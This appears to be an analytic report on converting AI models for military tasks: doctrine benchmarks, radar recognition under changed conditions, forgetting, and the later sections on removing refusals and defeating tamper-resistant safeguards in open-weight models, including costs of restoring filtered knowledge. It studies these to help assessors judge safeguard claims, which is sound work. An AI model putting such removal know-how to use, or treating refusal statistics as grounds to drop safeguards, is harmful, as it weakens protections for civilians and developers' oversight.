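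EdgeRunner AI prepared three of its four tests with a modified version of its training-data process, then removed questions that closely matched the training records. All three of its model's wins came on those tests. On the cyber test, which a person wrote from scratch, the model only tied. That test had only 142 questions, so a win would have required a large difference in scores. The pattern is therefore weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the model benefited from tests that resembled its training data.

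### What happened on real exams

The Army tested TRACLM on 577 human-written questions for officers, taken from courses at West Point and the Army's staff college. TRACLM got 69.9% right. Mistral's own chat model, from the same family as TRACLM's base model, got 60.8%, so the conversion seems to have added about 9 points. But Llama 3 8B, a newer model of about the same size with no special training on Army publications, got 72.9%.

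An ordinary civilian model had thus overtaken the Army's converted model by the time the paper came out. TRACLM did far better than Llama 3 on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence from a military text follows another (85.6% against 59.5%), but few users need that. Newer models may have overtaken Salute-LLM too, but nobody appears to have published a Salute-Bench score for Kimi K3 or another strong open model from 2026. If one of them reached 86% without fine-tuning, SALUTE's method would be of little use to anyone with the hardware to run the larger model, though it might still help someone with only a laptop.

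The French results suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate how well a model can recall facts. Training raised the score of Rousseau and colleagues' model on multiple-choice questions from 57.5% to 65.6%. When they asked for a fact without offering any options, the original model was right 5.6% of the time and no trained version was right more than 13.2% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model with no defence training, scored 69.1% with options and 9.6% without. A model can evidently pick out a right answer much more often than it can produce one, and someone in the field who asks for the range of a radio needs the model to produce it.

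### Planning and operations

All of these projects test whether a model can answer questions, and most of the answers are in a manual. One of EdgeRunner's medic questions is how to prevent disease in a deployed unit, and the reference answer paraphrases the relevant Army publication in one sentence. A model that answers such questions correctly would be useful as a reference tool, but these tests don't measure whether it could help run an operation.

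Planning requires many judgements that depend on one another, so a model can score well on single questions and still perform poorly on a long task. Suppose a plan requires ten judgements and a model gets each right 86% of the time, which is Salute-LLM's multiple-choice score. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right in only 22% of plans. At GPT-5's score of 92.2%, the figure is 44%. These percentages are only illustrations, because real staffs catch mistakes and real errors come in clusters.

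A planner must also deal with contradictory or late reports, respond when the situation changes after the plan is made, and notice when doctrine doesn't fit. The question sets leave these problems out. EdgeRunner's cyber test includes questions about mission planning, but explaining how to plan a mission is much easier than planning one.

The US Army War College has adapted a more demanding format, an oral exam, into a benchmark for language models. In the original, faculty question an officer and mark how well the answers connect the ideas of the course, how strategic the thinking is, and how clearly the officer communicates. The officer needs at least a B in all three to pass. Although an exam like this tests only how well a model talks about strategy, it can expose one that has memorised doctrine but can't apply it, because the examiners can follow up on a weak answer.

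To estimate the cost of converting a model for planning work, an assessor would need to test the original and fine-tuned models on the same simulated operation, with incomplete information and changing conditions, and have experienced officers judge the results. The training might cost no more than SALUTE's, but building the simulation and paying the officers could easily cost many times as much. The papers on EdgeRunner 20B, SALUTE, TRACLM and the French model report no such test, so the $11,000 estimate applies only to converting a model to answer questions about doctrine and defence news.

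## Checking whether a converted model works under changed conditions

Teams that convert a model usually test it on data much like the data they trained it on. The demonstration cost is what they spend to reach a good score on such a test. The dependable cost is what a user has to spend to reach the same score in the places and conditions where the model will be used, and to have evidence that it does. Park and colleagues paid only the demonstration cost for Salute-LLM, the small model trained on US military documents. They offer it for research and evaluation, and do not intend it for real operations or autonomous decision support.

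The difference between the two costs can be close to zero for a tool that sorts the same kind of document every week, but for other tasks it can be several times the demonstration cost. Four problems cause most of the difference.

| Problem | What happens | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The data in use differ from the training data | Accuracy falls on test data from a new place, angle, sensor or period |
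| Shortcut learning | The model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data | Accuracy stays far above chance when the tester hides the object itself |
| Negative transfer | Earlier training makes the model worse at the new task | A model trained from scratch on the same examples does better |
| Forgetting | Fine-tuning damages skills the model already had | Scores on general tests are lower after fine-tuning than before |

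### How much of a radar score comes from the vehicle

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for shortcuts in two collections of radar images. The older one, MSTAR, shows ten military vehicles and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on 3,671 MSTAR images named the right vehicle in 99.1% of 3,203 test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, vehicle included, and trained the network again on the remaining border, which was 16 pixels wide. It still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time. (These figures, like all of Shaya's, are averages over three training runs.)

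The network could do this because each type of vehicle appears on similar ground in the training and test images. Radar researchers have known about the problem since 2004, but it still affects how to interpret a 99% score.

The 73.3% accuracy shows that the background is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Shaya cites an earlier experiment that does show this. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the images given to a classifier already trained on whole images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Yet a network that Shaya trained on the vehicles alone scored 98.5%. The vehicles therefore contain nearly all the information a network needs, but training on whole images doesn't discourage a network from also using the background when it helps.

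The second collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains images of 40 civilian vehicle types that Liu and colleagues recorded in five scenes. The Air Force Research Laboratory used it in its experiment. On the collection's standard test, Shaya's network scored 90.8% with whole images and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, against 2.5% for guessing. The test divides the images at random into training and test sets. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so some end up in both sets. The laboratory's score of 98.8% comes from the same test, so it doesn't show how well the laboratory's model works under changed conditions.

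In a harder official test, Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. The table gives the percentage it identified correctly.

| What the network saw | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the cue that had helped the network in familiar scenes was reducing its accuracy in new ones. But the vehicle-only network also lost 64 points, so the shortcut explains only a small part of the fall. Some of the rest probably comes from changes in the vehicle's own radar signature. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux et al., 2026) explains that radar waves bounce between a vehicle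 and the ground beneath it, so the same vehicle looks different on another surface.

Pretraining on radar images didn't solve the problem. When Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, the Chinese radar model, it identified only 16.8% of the vehicles in new scenes. It also did better than the photograph model when given only the background, by 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR and 5.9 on MSTAR. Shaya suggests that radar pretraining may teach a model a lot about the texture of terrain, but hasn't tested this. It is less certain which model does better in new scenes, because SARATR-X scored slightly higher in Liu and colleagues' own benchmark (19.5% against 16.5%). The best result in that benchmark from a network using ordinary radar images is 33.6%, which is still too low for most purposes.

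A newer version may do better, but nobody seems to have published its score on the scene-change test. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) reports 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR, after pretraining that included 68,091 images from the same dataset. It also acknowledges that its results don't yet establish robustness to a different sensor or resolution.

### Viewing angles and incomplete reference data

An aircraft's radar views a vehicle at a depression angle that is small when the aircraft is low and far away and large when it is nearly overhead. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained networks on every combination of these angles that left out at least one, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested each network on the angles missing from its training set.

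On held-out images from the training angles, accuracy was between 71% and 89%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Accuracy at a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73% depending on which angle was missing from training, but accuracy also fell with distance when the test angle stayed the same. Tested at 60°, a network trained at 45° scored 41.6%, one trained at 30° scored 30.0%, and one trained at 15° scored 22.4%.

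Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. At a 15° gap, networks trained at one angle averaged 57.9%, and those trained at three averaged 56.3%. More variety might help someone with far more data at every angle, but Shaya didn't test that.

With 230 training images of each of 40 types, or 9,200 in all, a network reached 88% accuracy at 15° but only 22% at 60°. If nothing learned at one angle helped at another, covering all four angles equally well would take four times as many images, or 36,800. The true number is probably lower, because the network responds similarly to images from 30° and 45°. When Shaya split the 230 images per type between those two angles, accuracy on held-out images from them was still 85%.

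Labelling also took more work per image than the published total of 194,324 images implies. According to Shaya, that total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and the public release has 97,375 distinct images. The labelling took about 64 person-months, so each person-month yielded about 1,500 labelled images, half the apparent rate. The 68,091 training images alone would have taken about 45 person-months to label, rather than 22. At the corrected rate, labelling takes about 6 person-months for one angle and about 24 for four. These estimates cover only scenes already in the dataset and exclude the work of flying the radar. Liu and colleagues report that the whole project took nearly two years.

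An army will often have complete reference data for most vehicles and patchy data for a few. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other 10 types at 15° only. At 60°, the network correctly identified 9.0% of images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. Adding 60° images of the other 30 types therefore made the network worse at recognising these 10.

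The likely reason is that the network learned another shortcut, associating the look of the 60° angle with the 30 complete types because every training image taken at that angle showed one of them. It gave 89.5% of the images of incomplete types the name of a complete one, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among all 40 names. The effect was smaller at a 30° gap, where accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and slight at 15°, where it fell from 71.0% to 68.6%.

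The model scored 68.6% on the 30 complete types at 60°, so anyone who tested only those would think it was working fairly well. An assessor should ask for accuracy by vehicle type and angle, along with the scores for background alone and vehicle alone, which take only two extra training runs.

Shaya also suggests a safeguard. The radar's operators know the angle of each image, so software can compare the image with the reference image nearest in angle for each possible vehicle and pass it to an analyst if the difference is large. This adds little to the dependable cost for a user who already employs analysts, though the model then handles fewer images alone.

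These results come from one network trained on photographs and one radar model, each with a single training method. Better methods could raise the scores, so the exact size of each drop matters less than the fact that the standard test gave no indication of it.

### Filling the gaps with simulated images

Simulation may be a cheap way to cover missing angles and scenes, because the computer that draws each image can also label it. However, simulated images differ from real ones in noise, texture and many other details. This causes a distribution shift, which researchers call the synthetic-to-real gap, when a model trained on simulated images is used on real data.

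A model can score far worse on real data than on synthetic tests. In *UnrealEvent*, Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) trained a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The detector scored 0.991 out of 1 for vehicles on synthetic test images, but 0.074 on real traffic recordings, where it missed about 87% of the vehicles.

Fine-tuning the detector on 2,436 real images raised its vehicle score to 0.606, but nearly all of the improvement came from the real images rather than the earlier synthetic training. The researchers showed this by training another detector from scratch on the same real images, a comparison that many studies omit. Averaged over vehicles and pedestrians, that detector scored 0.501, while the two that began with synthetic training scored 0.496 and 0.481, depending on how much of the network the fine-tuning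 could change. The difference between 0.496 and 0.501 is within the margin of error, while 0.481 is a small case of negative transfer, in which the earlier training made the detector worse.

This simulation was simple, with the same body for every pedestrian, and better simulations may help more. Pretraining also doesn't usually cause negative transfer. *WaveMAE* (2025) pretrained a network on satellite images and found that this beat a random start on almost every task, and matched it on one where labelled data were plentiful. But for linear regression with more parameters than examples, *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) proves that starting from poorly related models can give worse predictions than ignoring them. Training a model from scratch is the only direct way to check whether pretraining helped or hurt, and this is cheap for a small vision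 model.

Simulation has worked much better for radar. Early models trained on simulated images reached between 55% and 71% accuracy on real MSTAR images. One method reached almost 95% on another dataset, then fell to 66% when researchers made the test slightly less favourable. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) reached almost 88% on MSTAR without using any real training images or adjusting the simulated vehicles to match the real ones.

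In its 2026 study, the group reached 86% accuracy with 21,600 images that one consumer graphics card produced in less than ten minutes. Adding varied ground surfaces brought the total to 648,000 images, took under four hours and raised accuracy to 87%. Without that variety in the training images, accuracy could drop by more than 4 points. Camus and colleagues had therefore measured one cause of the scene-change problem and found a partial remedy that took little computing time.

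These scores are about 12 points below Shaya's 99.1%, but they are better evidence of recognising the vehicles themselves, because a network trained on simulated ground can't have memorised which real patch of ground goes with which vehicle. However, the test covers only ten vehicles from one collection made in the 1990s, and the 2025 study's training angles came within 1° of the test angle. Neither study tested the cluttered scenes in which Shaya's network failed.

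*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence for detectors and finds that varied simulations often transfer better than realistic ones. It also finds that adding even a few real images can help a great deal, though nobody has fully explained why. An assessor can therefore treat simulated images as almost free where good simulators exist. The remaining cost is for real images, some for training and some to show that the model works outside the simulation.

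### Forgetting in language models

A language model can do well on a military test after fine-tuning and still have become a worse assistant. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on narrow tasks lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. This loss matters most when a request needs both the new skill and a general one. In one of the study's tests, the model must solve a mathematics problem and follow a rule for the answer, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that has learned the mathematics but lost the ability to follow instructions fails the whole question. A military model that answers doctrine questions correctly but can't keep to a report format would fail in the same way.

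*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) links forgetting to the mismatch between the model and its new data, so converting a model to a more distant domain should carry a greater risk of forgetting. But *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that the training method alone is not enough to predict how much a model will forget, and recommends giving the model the same general test before and after fine-tuning.

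Salute-LLM's developers did this. Their table of results seems to show that the finished model ended up better at general tasks than the model they started with (64.69 against 63.95), but the first average includes a test of instruction-following that the starting model didn't take. On the five tests that every version took, the averages were:

| Version | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|
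| Starting model | 63.95 |
| After continued pretraining | 62.96 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.09 |
| After preference training | 63.44 |

The model thus lost almost 3 points and recovered most of them. When Park and colleagues left out the general examples mixed into supervised fine-tuning, the average on all six tests after that stage was 56.00 instead of 61.72. Even with those examples, the computing cost about $830, so preventing most of the forgetting was cheap. The finished model still followed instructions less well than Alibaba's free chat version, scoring 71.0% against 76.3%.

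Some forgetting is also easy to reverse. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied a model specialised in mathematical proofs, whose accuracy at using software tools had fallen from 89.4% to nearly zero. Training on just 100 examples of tool use within mathematics restored much of its general tool-using ability. The skill had evidently survived in the weights, so an assessor who finds that a converted model has lost a skill shouldn't assume that restoring it would be expensive.

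Fine-tuning can damage a vision model's resistance to distribution shift in a similar way. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, an open-weight image model, raised its accuracy on a standard photograph test from 68.4% to 81.3%. But its average accuracy on three altered versions of that test fell from 62.6% to 60.4%, with a drop of 12 points on one of them. Other fine-tuning methods raised both figures, so this loss is also avoidable, but a user who checked only the standard test would miss it.

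The general tests can't measure how well Salute-LLM would handle unfamiliar military material. Its training and test data are mostly American and public, so an army with its own doctrine or classified procedures can't assume that the model would answer close to 86% of that army's questions correctly.

### Which users must pay for dependability

There is good reason to think that changed conditions make conversion expensive. Angles, scenes, sensors, weather and vehicle equipment all vary, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of factors. Camus and colleagues call it infeasible to collect enough real radar images to cover these combinations. They develop simulators, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Shaya's results also support it. Hofmeijer and colleagues argue that even a very broad training set can't guarantee that a model will keep working, because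 nobody can foresee every condition it will meet.

In war, the opponent can also change the conditions on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, also at TNO, fine-tuned a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, even though most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle. Adding synthetic images of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, which recovers less than half of the loss. Nets and branches cost the defender very little, and each new kind of disguise could require more training data. Part of the cost of a dependable model therefore recurs for as long as the opponent adapts.

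But some users can avoid most of this by controlling the setting. Shaya's network scored 96.8% in scenes it had trained on. A camera at the gate of a base films the same road every day, and an army on a static front can collect images of the same fields for months. A radar operator can often choose a flight path to match the angles in the reference data. For these users, the cost of a demonstration may be close to the full cost, at least until the opponent moves or hides.

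Other users can accept the errors. An accuracy of 22.8% among 40 vehicle types is nine times better than guessing, which might be good enough for choosing which images an analyst should look at first, though it is useless for deciding what to attack. Some users may also need a simpler answer than the exact type, such as whether an image contains a vehicle, but Shaya's figures don't measure that.

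An armed group that doesn't care much what it hits can use a model for attacks despite its errors. An assessor should therefore apply the dependable cost only to users who would insist on dependability. For a careless user, the relevant figure is the demonstration cost, or less if the user would accept a model that had never passed a test.

### Why unreliability is itself a harm to civilians

A model's poor performance in the field makes a weapon less useful for its owner's military aims, but it doesn't necessarily protect civilians. The model can mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, which endangers the people inside.

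Even a fairly accurate model can make many such mistakes, because civilian vehicles usually outnumber military ones. Suppose an area contains 950 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones (all the figures here are invented). A model that recognises 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian ones will flag 45 military and 95 civilian vehicles, so about two-thirds of those flagged will be civilian. If a change of scene doubles the false alarm rate to 20%, the model will flag 190 civilian vehicles, and the civilian share of those flagged will rise to about four-fifths.

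Incomplete reference data make this worse. A standard classifier can only output labels it was trained on, so a model trained only on military vehicles will give a military label to a bus or a tractor unless someone adds a way to reject unfamiliar objects. Shaya found that even vehicles the network had been trained on at another angle were mostly labeled as a different vehicle. Shaya describes these as confident identifications, although the experiment recorded only the labels and not the network's confidence in them. An operator who sees a specific label has little reason to suspect that the reference data were incomplete.

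Careful users are the most likely to discover that a converted model is unreliable under changed conditions and delay using it, while careless users may go ahead. An assessor should therefore record unreliability both as an obstacle for users who want an accurate model and as a possible source of harm if others use it regardless.

To measure the harm, an assessor needs to know how often a converted model mistakes civilian objects for military ones, under both familiar and changed conditions. None of these radar and camouflage tests measures this, because MSTAR and the camouflage study contain only military vehicles and ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian ones. The assessor would need a test set that mixes the two in realistic proportions and in scenes the model hasn't seen.

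## Judging claims that safeguards resist fine-tuning

Developers sometimes cite a chat model's refusals, or safeguards built to survive fine-tuning, as a reason why publishing the weights is safe. An assessor has to estimate how much effort an attacker would need to remove that protection. In most published tests, removing it took a few hours of computing or less, although an attacker may need more effort if the developer filtered the pretraining data and the missing texts are hard to find.

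### Refusals and skill are separate costs

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 general models and three military ones. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI. They chose realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the refusal rates are probably much higher than a soldier would see in everyday use. The table gives the results, in percent, for six open-weight models and for EdgeRunner 20B.

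| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| Kimi K2 Think | 22.3 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 |

The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or the model lacked the information.

EdgeRunner 20B is a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military use. The fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate, which fell from 78.5% to 77.4% on 1,500 AI-written variations of the veterans' questions. A user who trains a model in military skills therefore can't count on that training to also remove its refusals.

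DeepSeek R1, which had no military fine-tuning, answered two-thirds of the questions. The test measured only whether a model was willing to answer, not whether its answers were right. FitzGerald and colleagues later removed most of EdgeRunner 20B's refusals, lowering its refusal rate to 29.0%, while its scores on other military tasks dropped by only about 2% on average. Its refusal rate was still slightly higher than R1's, which users get without modifying the model.

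The effort needed to overcome refusals therefore depends heavily on the starting model. R1 is far too large for a laptop, so a user who needs a small model has fewer compliant ones to choose from. But a user can also start from a base model with no refusal training, as Park and colleagues did when they built Salute-LLM on Qwen3-8B-Base. They then had to train it to chat, which took most of their computing. Chat training examples can include refusals, so a model built this way may still refuse some requests.

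### What each kind of safeguard assumes about the attacker

Refusal training is easy to undo, and researchers have proposed many defences to make it, or the absence of a dangerous skill, last longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 of these defences into two strategies. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to wreck its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker (here, anyone who fine-tunes a model to undo its safeguards) is left with a useless model.

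The defences also differ in what they assume about the attacker. The first four rows of the table cover the designs in that survey, and the rest cover other approaches.

| Design | How it is meant to work | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stable region | The model keeps refusing when its weights or internal signals change slightly | Fine-tuning will change the model only slightly |
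| Scrambled signals | Harmful requests produce noise inside the model, which leaves little to build on | More training will not rebuild the useful signals |
| Rehearsed attack | The developer simulates short attacks and trains the model to withstand them | The real attack will resemble the rehearsal |
| Trap | Learning harmful behaviour damages the model's general abilities | More training will not break the link |
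| Data filtering | The developer leaves texts on a dangerous subject out of pretraining | The attacker cannot obtain the texts or afford to train on them |
| Slowed training | The developer rearranges the weights so that the answers stay the same but training becomes unstable | The attacker does not know how to reverse the rearrangement |
| Protected component | A small fixed part of the model blocks learning from harmful examples | The attacker will leave that part in place |

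An assessor can often reject a claim by comparing the attacker it assumes with the actual user. For example, in *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study a protected component against an attacker with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace the component, reasoning that these cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. They also point out that an attacker with far greater resources could simply train another model. These assumptions may be reasonable for a lone hobbyist, but an army that holds the whole model file has engineers who could work on the component, and SALUTE's developers had 255,000 defence examples.

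*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns to prefer those that score higher. The defence makes the model give nearly the same answer every time it receives a harmful request, so there are few differences between answers for it to learn from. It cut a measure of harmful answers after such attacks by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% and 10.1% for two earlier defences. However, Feng and colleagues assume that an attacker can afford to fine-tune a model but not to continue its pretraining. That assumption is wrong for almost any military user, since SALUTE's continued pretraining cost only about $20.

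Safeguards that slow training have a more basic limit, because an attacker who understands them can restore normal training by enlarging the model, using resources that grow only in proportion to the added size. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved this for a broad class of methods, including their own, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their method had made fine-tuning fail at every setting they tried once they applied it strongly enough. They still see a use for slowed training against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to defeat it.

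### From TAR to longer attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and described it as the first method to withstand the attacks its developers considered. They applied it to both weapons knowledge and refusals, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions did not hold after changes as small as a different random seed, training program or set of examples. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR out of the defences they compared with their own because it was resource-intensive and delicate to apply, and because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and worse at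 unrelated tasks.

Zloczower and colleagues asked what remains when a defence works as intended but the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences separately to each of four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every defended model, and an undefended copy of each original, with three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They did this at three training intensities, for a total of 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 using 1,000 new requests, and general ability using 600 multiple-choice questions.

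All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples.

Some of the 72 rises are very small, the smallest being 0.022. A defence called VAA did best. On Zephyr, one of the four models, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the attack. But the defended Zephyr was already much weaker than the undefended one at release, with a general score of 0.425 against 0.664, and its score fell as low as 0.378 during the attack. On Qwen3, another of the models, harmfulness under VAA rose to 0.363 before dropping to 0.241. The general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the same run, which is about what guessing would score on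 four-option questions, so the resulting model would be of little use to an attacker.

Elsewhere, attackers succeeded. The harmfulness score of Llama 2 with a defence called Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

Each run used only one random seed, and all of them used the same harmful examples, so the individual figures could change with other seeds or examples. None of the six defences scrambles internal signals. The attack was also small, since the longest run involved at most about 14 million tokens, which a modern accelerator could process in roughly half an hour at the speed assumed for SALUTE. VAA's success on Zephyr might not last against someone who paid for a few hours of computing.

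*TamperBench* (2026), another broad test, also found current defences largely unsuccessful. It evaluated 21 open-weight models, with and without added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It found no rule for predicting a model's resistance from its type. Base and chat models differed in resistance, but the type that resisted better in the Llama 3 family resisted worse in the Qwen3 family.

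### Filtering what the model learns in the first place

Most of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned, but data filtering aims to prevent it from learning the subject at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests.

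The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subject. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood, and it is the best published evidence for tamper resistance in a language model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens, or two passes through about 152 million tokens of text. SALUTE, a military conversion by Park and colleagues, used about 240 million tokens, made up of 107 million tokens of military documents and, counting repeats, about 135 million tokens of defence questions and answers. A conversion of that size is therefore within the range tested, though the comparison is rough and assumes that filtering works as well for military doctrine as it did for biology.

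There are good reasons to doubt that filtering military doctrine out of training data would prevent a model from being fine-tuned on it later. O'Brien and colleagues consider 305 million tokens a modest amount and expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for WMDP, a set of data and tests on several dangerous subjects that includes the biology material they used. SALUTE's 8,119 documents, by contrast, were free on official websites, so anyone could download the doctrine a developer had filtered out and put it back.

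A user might not need to restore the filtered knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it answered well, because filtering had not removed its ability to read. A document search, like the one that helped the ordinary Qwen3-8B on SALUTE's questions, can supply such passages. Filtering is also a poor substitute for refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not a general willingness to help with harmful requests.

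### How much of the resistance comes from filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing knowledge explains the resistance. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on questions from the biology test, holding some back. Before some runs, they adjusted the weights in a way that took little compute and changed how quickly the model learned but not its answers. The table gives percentage accuracy after 293 training steps.

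| Model | Questions used in training | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, with the change | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The change eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of its disadvantage on the others. A similar change to the unfiltered model slowed its fine-tuning so much that it seemed more resistant than the filtered one. The paper concludes that the resistance is an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model.

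Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The filtered model was still six points behind on the held-back questions, which are the better test of knowledge, although a gap of that size is uncertain with three runs per model. The attack was also far shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used test questions instead of scientific papers. A model can learn tricks from questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, about the same as the filtered model scored without the change.

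The theoretical part of the argument is stronger. It uses a constructed model that holds no information about a task, yet learns it in a single training step. A developer therefore can't prove that a model will be slow to learn a task by showing that it doesn't know the task now, and someone has to measure how quickly the model learns it.

### What it costs to put filtered knowledge back

The clearest measurements come from protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained such models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. Restoring the performance of the largest model, which has three billion parameters, took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost $47 to $79. By the usual rule of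 thumb, pretraining that model from scratch would take about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations and cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices, so fine-tuning cost less than half a percent as much.

Larger models took more computing to restore. A model with 650 million parameters needed roughly a quarter of the computing that the largest one did, and the smallest models recovered almost at once. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restoring a much larger model could take a great deal of computing if the trend continued. They don't count the work of finding and preparing the sequences, most of which are public.

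They also estimate that the attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 per run. Their paper describes the 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models were still resisting at that point. The $50 estimate is therefore for an attack that fell short. Most military users would spend more than that, but the cost of a successful attack of the same kind is unknown.

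Developers can strengthen filtering by also training a model to be bad at the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* with medicine as a harmless stand-in, alternating ordinary pretraining with short steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens from medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one at predicting such papers. With about a billion parameters, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, while one that was both filtered and suppressed needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold for their smallest model, so it may be larger at the sizes developers release.

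Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 2% of SALUTE's corpus. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would take about half a minute on a modern accelerator.

The table compares these results. The percentages relate the fine-tuning to the computing used in pretraining.

| Study | Parameters | Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Share of pretraining | Ability restored? |
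|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Yes, at predicting text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | Yes, at predicting text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Filtering | 12–20 GPU-hours | 0.25–0.42% | Yes, at predicting sequences |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtering | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | No, at answering questions |

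Fine-tuning thus undid filtering after 100,000 tokens in one study but had still not undone it after 305 million in another. The models, subjects and filters all differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study measured recovery. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which helps it predict the next word, without learning the facts needed to answer questions. Similarly, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than their filtered one after several times more fine-tuning than it had needed to catch up at predicting text. An assessor should ask how much fine-tuning it takes to restore performance on the military task itself, since restoring text prediction may take far less.

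### When protecting against a military task ruins a civilian one

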